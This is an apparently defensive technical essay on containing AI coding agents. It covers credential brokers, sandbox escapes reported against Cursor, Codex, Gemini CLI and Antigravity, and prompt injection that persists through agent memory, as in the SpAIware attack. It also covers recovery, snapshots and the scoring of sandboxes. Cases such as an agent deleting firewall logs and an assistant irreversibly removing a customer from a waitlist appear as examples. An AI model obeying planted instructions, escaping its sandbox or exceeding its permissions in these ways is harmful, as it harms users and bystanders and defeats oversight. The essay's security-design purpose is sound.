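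Docker had already applied the right rule elsewhere. NewReleases' *github docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3* reproduces notes for an earlier version that could drop credentials without approved destinations when it created a sandbox, if a strict setting was on. On 3 November 2026, Docker (2026) also stopped inserting custom secrets that had no destination host. The change for the 13 built-in services came 27 days later. A broker needs complete mediation here too, with a single check that every credential passes through each time it is used.

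### Short-lived tokens and separate identities

Designers can also make a stolen token less useful by limiting how long it works and what it permits. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment that helps compare the two limits. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images with decoy API keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic hidden inside. In the first round of 100 images, the AWS keys were first used after a median of 51 seconds, and all of them had been used within 15 minutes.

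A token that expired after an hour would still have worked for all of those first calls. But most bots first checked with AWS only whether the key was valid, and about half of the IP addresses made no other kind of call. Serious use of the other keys came later. About a month after the last image appeared, someone emptied an OpenAI account in less than a day. The researchers suspect that thieves test keys and resell them to buyers who use them later, by which time a short-lived token would have expired.

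In the second round, some OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used them to make a call that consumed paid tokens. The restrictions therefore protected the accounts' balances from the start, whereas a time limit takes effect only when the key expires. The experiment used keys in public images, which are stolen mostly by automated scanners. An attacker who has targeted a particular agent may use its credential at once, so the broker should limit both what the credential permits and how long it lasts.

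Cowork gives each VM a token of this kind for the session. The token has fewer permissions than the user has, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own access. On Vercel, when the firewall forwards a request to a customer's proxy, it attaches a signed statement of which team, project and sandbox the request came from. The proxy can exchange that statement for a credential that permits only what the sandbox needs.

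For each session, the coding agent's broker could likewise obtain a token that can push to only one repository and expires after an hour. The broker would still need lasting authority to request these tokens, and that authority would need as much protection as the original token did.

Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, with the user's permissions. It thinks the answer may be a blend of the two. With a separate identity, the code-hosting site would record that the agent pushed a change, and the developer could cancel the agent's access without losing her own.

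A separate identity is riskier when several people share an agent. Suppose a company gives an agent its own account, which can read every project. An employee with access to only one project could ask the agent about another, and the agent's account would let it read that project for her. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. If the agent used the employee's permissions instead, it could do everything she can, including things the task doesn't need. One way to combine the two is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person it is working for have permission. If the agent may read projects A and B, and the person may read B and C, the agent could then read only B.

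### Using a credential without seeing it

An attacker who manipulates the agent may not need to copy the token, because the broker will add it to any request that satisfies the rules. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* describes this situation in Docker Sandboxes. The developer's SSH key stays on her computer, but Docker forwards requests from the sandbox to the program that holds the key, so that the agent can push code. A hostile program in the sandbox can therefore use the key while the session lasts, even though it can't copy it. Docker's network policy limits this by refusing SSH connections unless a rule names the address and port.

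If a comment on issue 212 manipulates the coding agent, the damage depends on how narrow the broker's rule is:

| When the broker adds the token | What the manipulated agent could still do |
|---|---|
| To any request to the code-hosting site | Read private projects, delete work, or give the attacker's account access |
| Only to pushes to this repository | Push harmful code or overwrite existing work |
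| Only to pushes to a review branch of this repository | Propose harmful code, which a person may fail to notice |

With the broadest rule, the attacker can make borrowed access permanent. If the agent adds the attacker's account to a project, that account keeps its access after the session ends and the developer cancels the token. A broker should therefore refuse requests that create keys, add users or change permissions, even if the token's owner is allowed to do these things.

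A narrow rule doesn't limit how often the agent acts. The broker may also supply the key for the model provider's API, and a manipulated agent could run up a large bill with requests that each look normal. A spending cap or an hourly request limit would keep the bill down. Neither would stop a single harmful push, which the broker can't distinguish from any other push.

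## Files, memory and logs that outlast or leave the sandbox

Most of the coding agent's work does not go through the broker. The agent edits files in the project folder, which the container shares with the laptop so that the developer can see the fix. When she opens that folder in her editor, programs running with all of her privileges read files that the agent may have written.

A handoff happens when a component outside the sandbox reads or runs something produced inside it. Displaying a file as text is fairly safe. The danger comes from components that run code in response to a file, and a code editor has many of these. Its Python extension, for example, may look for the project's own copy of Python and start it. If a manipulated agent has altered that copy, the attacker's code runs on the laptop, outside the sandbox, even though the agent wrote only where it had permission.

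### Pillar Security's findings

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring handoffs.

| Product | Component outside the sandbox | Assumption that failed | Vendor's response |
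|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Python extension | The project's copy of Python is safe to start | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git integration | Git's settings are always in a folder with the usual name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook runner | The user chose the project's hooks | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Editor's task runner | A person wrote the project's task settings | Downgraded as hard to exploit |
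| Antigravity | macOS services | A list of forbidden operations covers all the dangerous ones | Downgraded as hard to exploit |
| Codex | Git, run without approval | A command with a read-only name changes nothing | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop | Restricting the agent's process restricts what other programs do for it | Fixed in Cursor only |

The first four rows are handoffs. In the other three, the agent could use a command or service directly, so the fixes differ: a sandbox profile that denies everything not listed, a check on a command's arguments as well as its name, and a block on Docker's control socket.

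NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* explains that when the agent finished its turn, Cursor could use the user's privileges to run hook commands from a file the agent had created. Claude Code's earlier hook flaw took effect before the user had trusted the folder. A trust prompt would do little against the Cursor flaw, because the agent can write the file after the user has answered the prompt.

Pillar's summary lists the Docker problem as fixed, but *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes three different responses. Cursor fixed the problem and rated it high-severity. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because its current permissions block such sockets unless someone allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

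Google left both Antigravity flaws unpatched, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google considered them hard to exploit because the attacker needs social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing hidden instructions. This is a weak reason to downgrade a flaw in a coding agent, since the developer in the running example trusts a stranger's repository as part of her job.

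The pattern is older than AI agents. In 2022, Microsoft described a flaw in the sandbox around Word on macOS. Word could write to a folder of files that macOS runs, without Word's restrictions, when the user signs in. Microsoft blocked writes to that folder and others like it. The fix caused little disruption because a word processor has no need to write there. A coding agent, however, has to write in the folder that other development tools read.

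Vendors keep creating new handoffs as they add features. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports Forever Security's finding that in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a web page stored in the project could read files elsewhere on the disk once the user opened it in the tool's built-in browser. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted the page to its project folder but did not apply that limit to background scripts the page started. Codex had no such limit. VS Code and Codex were still unfixed on 29 October. Microsoft and Anthropic had declined Forever's reports because the user must first trust the project, although Anthropic accepted a report that Noma filed a day later. Gal Weizman of Forever objects that everyone clicks "Trust" because an agent is unusable in an untrusted project.

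The outside component can also be a program that publishes the agent's output. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on agents that answer pull requests automatically. One part of the system approved a command because it looked safe, and another posted the command's output publicly by default. Together they leaked secrets from Anthropic's own pipeline. Anthropic patched each route Meged reported, and he then found another. A more lasting fix would be to withhold output by default if the command could have read a secret.

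### Instructions that return in later sessions

Whatever an agent stores in one session also becomes part of the model's input in later sessions, when the hostile text that led the agent to store it may no longer be present.

In 2024, a researcher demonstrated this on ChatGPT's macOS application, in an attack called SpAIware. A hostile document or website could make the model save instructions in Memories, a feature that keeps information about the user for later conversations. ChatGPT then sent the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker by including them in the address of an invisible image. The application treated Memories as the user's own preferences, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that it could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it. Blocking unknown servers would have stopped the leak, but the planted instructions would have stayed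 in memory until someone deleted them.

Agents now store much more than they did in 2024. Anthropic lists product memory, project instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents as places where an attacker could plant instructions, and compares this to the methods intruders use to keep access to a computer. It presents this as a growing risk but doesn't report any such incident in its own products.

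Suppose the hostile comment on issue 212 leads the coding agent to add a line to its notes telling it to skip a security test before each push. Deleting the comment doesn't remove the line. If the agent instead adds the line to the project's instruction file and pushes that file, every other developer who downloads the project also gets the line. NVIDIA makes the same point about hooks. The risk is greater with a scheduled agent, because it may load the instruction when nobody is watching.

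### Defences and their costs

NVIDIA's red team would forbid the agent to change its own configuration, including instruction files, hooks and tool server settings, even if the user approves. A person would have to make any change by hand. This rule would have stopped the agent from exploiting Cursor's hook flaw, but it would also prevent the agent from helping the developer set up a hook or improving its own instructions.

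Such a rule depends on a complete list of protected files. Cursor's git flaw bypassed one because the settings were in a folder with an unexpected name. The list also can't include everything that runs code, because a coding agent has to edit build scripts and tests. Cohen and colleagues therefore also recommend restricting the programs that read the files, where possible under the same policy as the agent. The developer could run her editor's extensions and all tests inside the container, but this would take more setup, and any extension that needs anything on her laptop outside the container would stop working.

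Shared folders can have narrower permissions too. Claude Cowork offers a read-only mode and one that lets the agent write but not delete. Read-only access stops the agent from passing anything out through the folder, but also from fixing bugs in the files there. The no-delete mode still lets the agent add dangerous new files.

A person can review the agent's files before anything on the laptop uses them, but only if the product waits for her answer and shows her where the files will really be written. Wiz's research on symbolic links found both kinds of failure. ITPro reports that Windsurf wrote its changes to disk before the Accept and Reject buttons appeared. In Claude Code, the model identified a link's target as Claude's own settings file, but the approval prompt named the file as "project settings.json". Anthropic rejected the Claude Code report because the user had trusted the folder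 and approved the edit, though current versions of Claude Code resolve the link.

Even a list of changes that hasn't been tampered with can omit files that version control ignores, which usually include the project's copy of Python. The developer can avoid this problem by not sharing the folder with the agent. Instead, the agent gives her a patch, a text file listing its changes to the source code, and she reads it before applying it to a clean copy of the project. An altered Python or git setting then stays in the container. However, she can no longer edit alongside the agent, and she has to read changes to tests and build scripts as carefully as the fix itself, because they will run on her laptop.

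The orchestration code can record which session created each memory entry and what the model had read by then, and load only entries that the user wrote or approved. Under the strict labelling rules of information-flow control, everything the coding agent notes down after reading issue 212 is untrusted, even a harmless reminder of how to start the tests. The developer must either approve such notes or let the agent work them out again each time. Anthropic expects more products to scan stored state with a classifier when a session starts. A classifier would let through more of the useful notes, but also some hostile ones.

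Replacing a sandbox deletes whatever has built up inside it. NVIDIA warns that a long-running sandbox collects downloaded libraries, generated scripts, cached credentials and code from earlier projects, all of which an intruder could use. It suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or command, or rebuilding the sandbox regularly, such as once a week for a virtual machine. With a weekly rebuild, malicious code that arrives at a random moment survives for three and a half days on average. With a new sandbox per task, the code survives no longer than the task, but the agent has to reinstall the project's libraries and loses any unfinished work. Neither approach cleans the shared project folder or memory stored outside the sandbox.

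### Detecting a manipulated agent

A clean log is weak evidence that nothing happened, because a manipulated agent's log may show only authorised calls or no calls at all. By the last round of his tests on Anthropic's pipeline, Meged was recovering secrets without connecting to a server of his own, writing a file or leaving a log entry.

Handoffs are easy to miss because the agent writes a file and an editor extension reads it a moment later on the same laptop, under the same user account, with no network traffic between them. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording which files the agent wrote, which outside programs read them, and whether a program started as a result. An investigator could then find a harmful handoff without knowing beforehand which settings were dangerous. Pillar's product does this, but the post doesn't give its false alarm rate, which could be high because editors routinely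 read files the agent has written.

Security software on the laptop can't inspect Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators depend on event logs exported afterwards. Investigators can use these logs to reconstruct an attack and to search many sessions for other agents that read the same hostile text. The logs are much less useful for stopping an attack. Bots in the Stony Brook experiment typically tried leaked AWS keys within a minute, so an administrator who collects logs every hour would usually be too late to prevent their use.

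Live monitoring inside the virtual machine could interrupt an attack, but a program that took control of the machine could switch the monitor off or feed it false data. In the running example, the developer's company would do better to monitor connections at the proxy, uses of the token at the broker and new files in the shared folder as they occur. A program confined to the container could not alter those records. This monitoring would miss commands that stay inside the container, so exported logs remain useful for those.

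Investigators can also spread an attack by accident. After the phishing exercise in which Claude Code leaked cloud credentials, Anthropic employees shared the working prompt in Slack. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the employees added a canary, a distinctive string that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the text. A canary doesn't prevent this kind of spread. It is safer to keep hostile text where no agent can read it, and to give any agent that helps investigate no tools that could do harm.

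### Recovery, step by step

If the developer finds that issue 212 has manipulated her agent, the order in which she responds matters.

1. She stops the agent, along with its sub-agents and any scheduled runs. Otherwise it may continue acting, or request new credentials to replace those she cancels.
2. She revokes its credentials at the services that issued them. Deleting the container first would leave a stolen token working elsewhere. Separate session tokens, like Cowork's, make this step easier.
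3. She discards the container, after saving its logs and a copy of its disk for the investigation.
4. She inspects what survives: the agent's notes, instruction files, scheduled tasks, and everything in the project folder that her editor or git may run. She should use a plain text viewer, since opening the folder normally could trigger the handoff she is looking for. If one has already run, she has to treat the laptop as compromised too.
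5. She undoes the agent's effects on other systems, such as pushed code, altered issues and accounts added to a project. Some effects, like a leaked password, are beyond undoing, and she can only replace the password.

Revocation works only if the service checks for it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested single-use approvals that an agent regained when someone restored it to an earlier state. A service that checked only the approval's digital signature accepted both attempts at reuse, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused every attempt.

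### Why restoring a snapshot is not enough

Many agent products save checkpoints, but what a checkpoint restores varies by product, so restoring one may not be a quick substitute for the last three steps. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems and sorted them into three types.

| Type of checkpoint | Examples | What it restores | What it leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
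| Agent state | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, progress and results | Project files, running programs, outside services |
| Project files | Cline, Hermes | Files in the project folder, sometimes with part of the conversation | Running programs, files elsewhere, outside services |
| Whole sandbox | E2B | Files, memory and running programs | Outside services, and agent state kept outside the sandbox |

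Restoring even the most complete type of snapshot doesn't change anything outside the container. If the developer restores her container to a moment before the agent read issue 212, the harmful push is still on the code-hosting site and the hostile comment is still on the tracker. When she asks for the fix again, the agent reads the comment again, and the attacker gets another chance. The snapshot may also be too recent. If the comment led the agent to save a malicious note on Monday and she noticed on Thursday, restoring Wednesday's snapshot brings the note back.

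A partial restore can leave an agent with a combination of files and records that never existed before. In one of Wu and colleagues' demonstrations, Hermes, a general-purpose agent, removed malware from a project and checked the result. Restoring the earlier files brought the malware back, but the agent kept its record that the check had passed and released the infected version. Nobody had tampered with the checkpoint or the check. The failure happened because the system still treated the check as valid after the files changed. Storing a hash of the checked files with the result, and comparing it with the current files before release, would reveal the change.

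A restored agent may also lack a record of what it has already done. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks a cloud service for a new credential and fails before recording it. After the restore, the agent asks again and receives a second credential, while the first remains active but unrecorded. The developer should therefore use the issuing service's list, not the agent's, when revoking credentials.

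Ordinary programs attach the same reference number to each retry so that the receiving system, such as a bank, can recognise a duplicate. But a model may write a new number each time. In Zheng and colleagues' test with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a second payment, while ten runs without a restore led to none. The test used only one model and one agent product, but the researchers also found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks. They propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a repeated request would receive the recorded answer, and a changed request would need an explicit decision to go ahead. A second model would judge whether two requests mean the same thing, which would introduce its own errors. The researchers had not yet built the system.

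Researchers have paid little attention to recovery of any kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It warns that recovery can restore a permission someone has revoked. Before a restored agent resumes work, the developer should rerun its tests, apply the current permissions instead of the saved ones, and compare its record of completed actions with the logs of the services it used.

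## What a containment analysis should cover, with a worked example

A containment analysis records what a particular agent could reach, which parts of the design have to work to contain it, and what damage would follow if each part failed. Ideally, the analyst writes it before the agent starts real work. The record makes recovery from a failure quicker.

### Ten questions in order

1. What needs protecting?
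2. Who can supply input to the agent?
3. Which components have to work for the limits to hold?
4. What can the agent reach, directly and through other services?
5. What happens if an attacker controls everything the model writes?
6. What happens if an attacker takes over each trusted component?
7. Which single failure would defeat several defences?
8. What persists after the session?
9. How would anyone notice a failure, and how would they undo it?
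10. What risk remains, and who accepts it?

The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. An analyst has to know what an agent can reach to estimate what it would do if manipulated, and a risk has to be estimated before anyone can sensibly accept it.

For the coding agent, the things to protect include the source code, the database password, the code-hosting token, the developer's other files and her account with the model provider. An analysis can easily overlook people who never use the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The assistant's user lost nothing, so an analysis that listed only the user's data and accounts would have missed the harm to the other customer.

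The analyst should note whether each source of input can supply text, code or configuration. Someone who comments on issue 212 can supply only text. The publisher of a library supplies code, and perhaps documentation that the model reads. The cloned repository supplies text in its README, code in its tests and configuration in its settings files, so it deserves the closest attention. The list of sources should also include a prompt that the developer pastes from an email and the agent's notes from earlier sessions.

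The trusted computing base is the set of components that have to work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the reference monitor to consist of several programs, such as a proxy and a tool gateway, provided that together they check every relevant action and the agent can't bypass them. The analyst therefore needs to list routes as well as components. The coding agent's network traffic goes through the proxy, its pushes through the broker, and its changes to issues through the tool server, but its files go directly to the laptop through the shared folder without being checked.

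A check also has to happen where a program can tell what an action does. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, which act by clicking and typing. A rule about clicks would make little sense, because a click can do almost anything, so ceLLMate applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce. For the same reason, the analyst shouldn't assume that a proxy can block uploads if it doesn't decrypt traffic.

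The analyst can use the reachability calculation from the discussion of network access to find what the agent can reach through other services. The next two questions need separate answers, because a manipulated model can do only what its permissions allow, while a failed limit may expose much more. Permissions matter even when every component works. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions let it write almost anywhere, although it doesn't need that access to install patches.

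A published analysis should also state what it leaves unprotected. *Secure agent setup*, Apache Magpie's guide to running coding agents, lists three failures it defends against: an agent reading a password file while trying to be helpful, hidden text in an incoming report prompting it to hand over credentials, and a session inheriting keys from environment variables. The guide says that secrets on the computer are still at risk, but only within the project folder, which is specific enough for a reader to check. All three failures concern credentials, so someone worried about harmful changes to the code would need a longer list.

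The person who accepts the remaining risk should be entitled to do so. The developer can accept a risk to her own laptop, but a risk to her company's customer database is a decision for whoever is responsible for that database.

### What published guidance covers

The Australian guidance comes closest to covering all ten questions. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 as joint work by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, the agent's behaviour, the structure of connected agents and tools, and accountability. It recommends threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how), deciding who owns each risk, keeping logs where agents can't write to them, and ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

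The agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding harm caused by interactions between components as well as by faulty components. The theft of files from Claude Cowork through an approved address shows why this is useful, because the proxy and the Files API each worked as designed.

The guidance recommends several overlapping layers of defence but doesn't explain how to check that one flaw can't defeat them all. It also suggests that several agents should jointly approve actions of moderate risk, and that a person should also approve high-risk ones. If those agents use the same model and read the same hostile text, their votes are not independent, so three approvals may provide little more assurance than one.

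The agencies' general advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably rules out an agent that can push code to a shared repository. Many organisations will deploy such agents anyway, and they need the detailed parts of the guidance more than its general advice.

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025), to which more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed, is separate from OWASP's list of MCP risks. It covers both manipulation and conventional attacks, including hijacking of an agent's behaviour, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and unexpected code execution. A developer can use it to check whether her analysis has left out a kind of attack. But she can't learn from a general list that her tool server runs outside her container. She has to examine her own system to find that out, and the same is true for most of the ten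 questions.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as guidance on how an organisation governs risk, a level above any particular sandbox. NIST's Zero Trust Architecture is more useful for questions of identity. The six agencies cite it and recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and checking its authority at every request.

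The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework for agents. Its separate Agentic Trust Framework grades an agent's autonomy in four stages, from "Intern" to "Principal". The Coder executive found that none of these frameworks divides a single sandbox into parts and scores each one.

### Scoring a sandbox

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which a developer published in March 2026, does score sandboxes this way. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4:

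- 0 means nothing enforces a limit.
- 1 means the program inside can ignore or avoid the limit.
- 2 means separate software enforces it, and an operator can change it.
- 3 means the operating system's kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4 means the thing to protect isn't in the sandbox at all, or the hardware separates it.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely someone can adjust the limit. The table rates the coding agent on the strength scale, using the rules in the taxonomy's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*. The scores are rough because they are based on a description rather than tests.

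| Layer | Question | Control in the running example | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | A container that shares the laptop's kernel | 2 |
| Resource limits | Can it use up the processor, memory or disk? | None | 0 |
| File system | What can it read, change or delete? | It can see only the project folder | 2 |
| Network | What can it contact? | A proxy, which is the only route out | 2 |
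| Credentials | Can it see or steal secrets? | A broker outside the container | 4 |
| Action governance | Can it carry out destructive operations? | The broker's rule about pushes | 2 |
| Observability | Can anyone see what it did? | Logs that a program in the container can change | 1 |

The file-system limit would normally score 3, but it depends on the container, so under the guide it can't score higher than the container's isolation. The broker can score 4 because it runs outside the container and would keep the token even if controls inside the container failed.

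The guide then uses the scores to determine which threats a design handles. It treats data theft as "addressed" if the file-system, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The coding agent meets this standard, but a hostile test could still upload the source code to an attacker's account at the model provider, because the network score measures how hard the proxy is to bypass and not what approved destinations can do with the data. A high score is also weak evidence that a layer's code is correct. For example, Docker's broker would have earned the top score for credentials despite its approval flaw.

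A sandbox with a higher total score can still offer less protection against a particular threat. E2B, a cloud sandbox, scores 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1 on the first five layers, nothing for action governance, and 1 for observability, for a total of 16. Claude Code's local sandbox scores 3, nothing, 3, 3 and 1 on the first five, 2 for action governance, and 2 for observability, for a total of 14. If the worry is that an agent might delete something on a remote service, the guide's standard is at least 2 on both the network and action-governance layers. Only Claude Code meets it, because E2B scores nothing for action governance.

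The scores are also only ranks, so moving from 0 to 1 may improve security more or less than moving from 3 to 4. A company should therefore compare each score with what a particular threat requires, since strong isolation can't make up for a credential that the agent can read.

For the same reason, when someone combines two products, the taxonomy takes the higher score on each layer rather than adding the scores. Combining E2B with a tool called Warden raises the credential score from 1 to 2, gives a 2 in action governance, where E2B had a gap, and raises observability from 1 to 2. This is more sensible than addition, since two controls that each score 2 don't amount to one that scores 4. But it assumes that each product's controls cover everything that runs in the other. If E2B runs a program whose traffic doesn't go through Warden, Warden's score doesn't apply to that program, so the guide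 recommends testing the combined system.

The guide rates what a product can do once configured and notes weaker defaults separately. Claude Code scores 3 for isolation, although its sandbox is off by default and failed commands may run again outside it. Under the guide's rules, allowing commands to run again outside the sandbox reduces a score to 1. Users should therefore score the settings they have.

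The taxonomy covers 26 products and is still awaiting community review. The Coder executive says nearly all of its scores come from documentation. He tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face but mostly couldn't, because the public accounts he used called it "highly isolated" without naming the isolation mechanism. He also found two gaps in the taxonomy. No layer covers the response to a containment failure, such as stopping the agent or replacing its credentials, and the observability score reflects the quality of the logs but not how quickly a warning reaches a person.

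### The coding agent, component by component

The next table applies the questions to a plain version of the running example. The container shares the laptop's kernel. The proxy checks only the name of each site. The package registry is a server on the company network that can connect to any site. The broker adds the token to any push to the developer's repository, but the token allows changes to all her projects. The agent and the laptop share the project folder.

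| Component | Manipulation | Conventional attack | Limit that holds | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hostile text chooses every tool call | An attacker who broke into the provider could do the same | Container, proxy and broker | The project, the issue tracker and the provider account |
| Orchestration code | It passes on the hostile text and runs the calls | A hostile test alters it, since both run in the container | Container, proxy and broker | Logs, and any approval prompt it displays |
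| Container | The model runs any command inside | A kernel flaw lets a program out onto the laptop | After an escape, only the permissions of her accounts | Her other files, the token and the tracker login |
| Proxy | Data goes to an attacker's account at an approved site | A flaw lets traffic reach any address | The broker still holds the token | Source code and the database password |
| Package registry | The model installs a hostile package | An attacker uses the registry's own connections | The container confines the package; nothing limits the registry | The build server and customer database |
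| Credential broker | The broker adds the token to a harmful push | An attacker copies the token | The one-repository rule, or the token's permissions if it leaks | This repository, or all her projects if it leaks |
| Tool server | The model edits or closes issues | Hostile code runs on the laptop | The login's permissions; nothing protects the laptop | The issue tracker, or all her files |
| Project folder | The agent writes a file that her editor or git will run | A hostile test writes the same file without the model | None once she opens the folder | The whole laptop |

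The rows for the container, the tool server and the project folder all lead to the laptop, where the proxy and the broker also run. An attacker who gains control of the laptop can therefore read her files, take the token and switch off the network limits. The defences look separate from inside the container, so the analyst has to ask what they share.

The table also shows the limits of some improvements. A better filter for hostile text would make manipulation less likely but would not affect the conventional attacks. Moving the container into a microVM would block only one of the three routes to the laptop. The project folder is the easiest of those routes to use because it requires no flaw in the container.

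Suppose the developer and her company revise the design. The model's row stays the same, because hostile text could still determine every tool call. The other entries change as follows.

| Component | Change | Exposed before | Exposed afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | Send a copy of each log entry outside the container | All logs | New entries, which a hostile program could falsify | Storage for the copies |
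| Container | Run it inside a microVM | The laptop, through one kernel flaw | The laptop, if the attacker also has a flaw in the hypervisor | More setup |
| Proxy | Decrypt traffic to the model provider and accept only this session's key | Data sent to any account there | Data in her own account | The proxy can read every request to the provider |
| Package registry | Let it contact only PyPI | The build server and customer database | PyPI, including any hostile packages on it | Packages from elsewhere need approval |
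| Credential broker | Use an hour-long token that can push only to a review branch | All her projects, if the token leaked | The review branch, for up to an hour | Someone has to review each change |
| Tool server | Use the tracker company's hosted server, with a login for this project only | The laptop and every project on the tracker | This project's issues | One more approved destination, whose owner can change the server at any time |
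| Project folder | Have the agent return a patch instead of sharing the folder | The laptop, as soon as she opened the folder | Whatever harmful code she misses in the patch | She can't edit alongside the agent |

Most of these changes move a danger to a smaller part of the system instead of removing it. Two depend on a person reading code carefully, and neither would reliably stop a subtle security bug that the agent wrote into a plausible fix. The proxy has also become a more important part of the trusted computing base, because it now handles decrypted requests.

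The company should therefore record the remaining risks beside the design. For example, it might record that a harmful change could pass review, that the head of the development team accepts this risk until the next release, and that giving an agent permission to merge its own changes would require a new decision. Each entry should include who accepted the risk and what would trigger a review, because a risk accepted temporarily can otherwise easily become permanent.

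### When two defences fail together

Some attacks need both a successful manipulation and a broken boundary. The usual way to estimate the chance of such an attack is to multiply the two probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

Suppose that in 100,000 sessions, hostile text manipulates the model in 2,000 (2%) and the boundary around the agent fails in 1,000 (1%). If the failures are independent, the chance of both in one session is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so both happen in about 20 sessions.

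Now suppose that a single flaw causes 500 of the manipulations and 500 of the boundary failures, in the same sessions. A hijacked release of the tool server could do this in the original design, because it could return hostile text to the model while also running commands on the laptop. The overall rates are still 2% and 1%. The other 99,500 sessions contain 1,500 manipulations and 500 boundary failures, which coincide by chance in about eight sessions. The total chance is:

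0.005 + (0.015 × 0.005) ÷ 0.995 ≈ 0.0051

Both defences now fail in about 508 sessions instead of 20, roughly 25 times as many, although neither has become weaker on its own.

Suppose the company adds a third barrier that fails 1% of the time. Joint failures would fall from 508 to about five if the new barrier fails independently of the others, but about 500 would remain if the shared flaw gets past it too. Moving the tool server off the laptop would help more than adding another barrier there, because a hijacked server could still deceive the model but could no longer run commands outside the container.

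Failures can also depend on each other without a shared flaw. An attacker who has manipulated a capable model can use it to search for weaknesses in the boundary, so the boundary is more likely to fail in those sessions. To estimate the chance that both fail, the analyst should multiply the chance of manipulation by the chance that the boundary fails against an agent that is already hostile. The second probability is hard to estimate and may rise whenever someone installs a stronger model.

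### Testing the claims

Each entry under "limit that holds" is a claim that someone can test. The simplest way is to leave out the model. The tester assumes it is hostile and runs a script inside the container that attempts the harmful actions directly. For the coding agent, the script would try to:

- open a file outside the project folder, including through a symbolic link;
- look up and contact an address that isn't on the allowlist;
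- upload a harmless marked file to a test account at the model provider;
- push to a different repository, and to the main branch of this one;
- change the agent's configuration and erase its logs;
- reach an internal server through the package registry.

A script tests the boundary better than an attempt to trick the model, because if the model refuses, the tester learns nothing about the boundary. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude refused once in 25 runs, and a tester who saw only that run could have concluded that the credentials were safe.

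The script should also attempt a few permitted actions, such as downloading a library. A container with a broken network connection would pass every test that checks whether a connection is blocked, and the developer would then probably loosen the rules to get it working. All secrets in the test should be fake, and the outside accounts should belong to the tester, because some attempts may succeed. The tester should first confirm that nothing in the environment connects to a real system by mistake, since such a connection occurred in Anthropic's security evaluations.

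If the analysis is meant to show that an attempted action would be noticed as well as blocked, the tester should measure how long the warning takes to reach a person and how long that person takes to stop the agent. A person is unlikely to react as fast as the bots in the Stony Brook experiment, so warnings about the most dangerous actions should stop the agent automatically. The Coder executive suggests a similar order for AI laboratories, with automatic shutdown first, then an on-site safety officer, then an outside regulator who audits both.

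*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* comes with a program called ast-probe that automates part of this work. It runs inside a sandbox, checks all seven layers and produces a score without destroying anything or copying secrets. The paper lists the program's limitations. It can't detect monitoring that happens outside the sandbox, it may misidentify some virtual machines as unprotected computers, and it can't assess how a sandbox protects secrets if there are none to find. Its network tests contact only well-known public sites, so they wouldn't reveal an upload to the wrong account on an approved site. The program is a useful first check, but the developer still needs tests written for her own design.

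The enforcement code needs separate tests, because a script in the container sends only the requests its author thought of. Engineers can send large numbers of odd or malformed requests directly to the proxy and the broker. Good test cases based on earlier flaws include a site name with unusual capitals, a request too large for the checker, a network restart, and an updated kit that names a new destination for a key. Engineers should also stop the proxy and confirm that the container loses its connection. If traffic still gets out, the limit relied on programs using the proxy when nothing forced them to.

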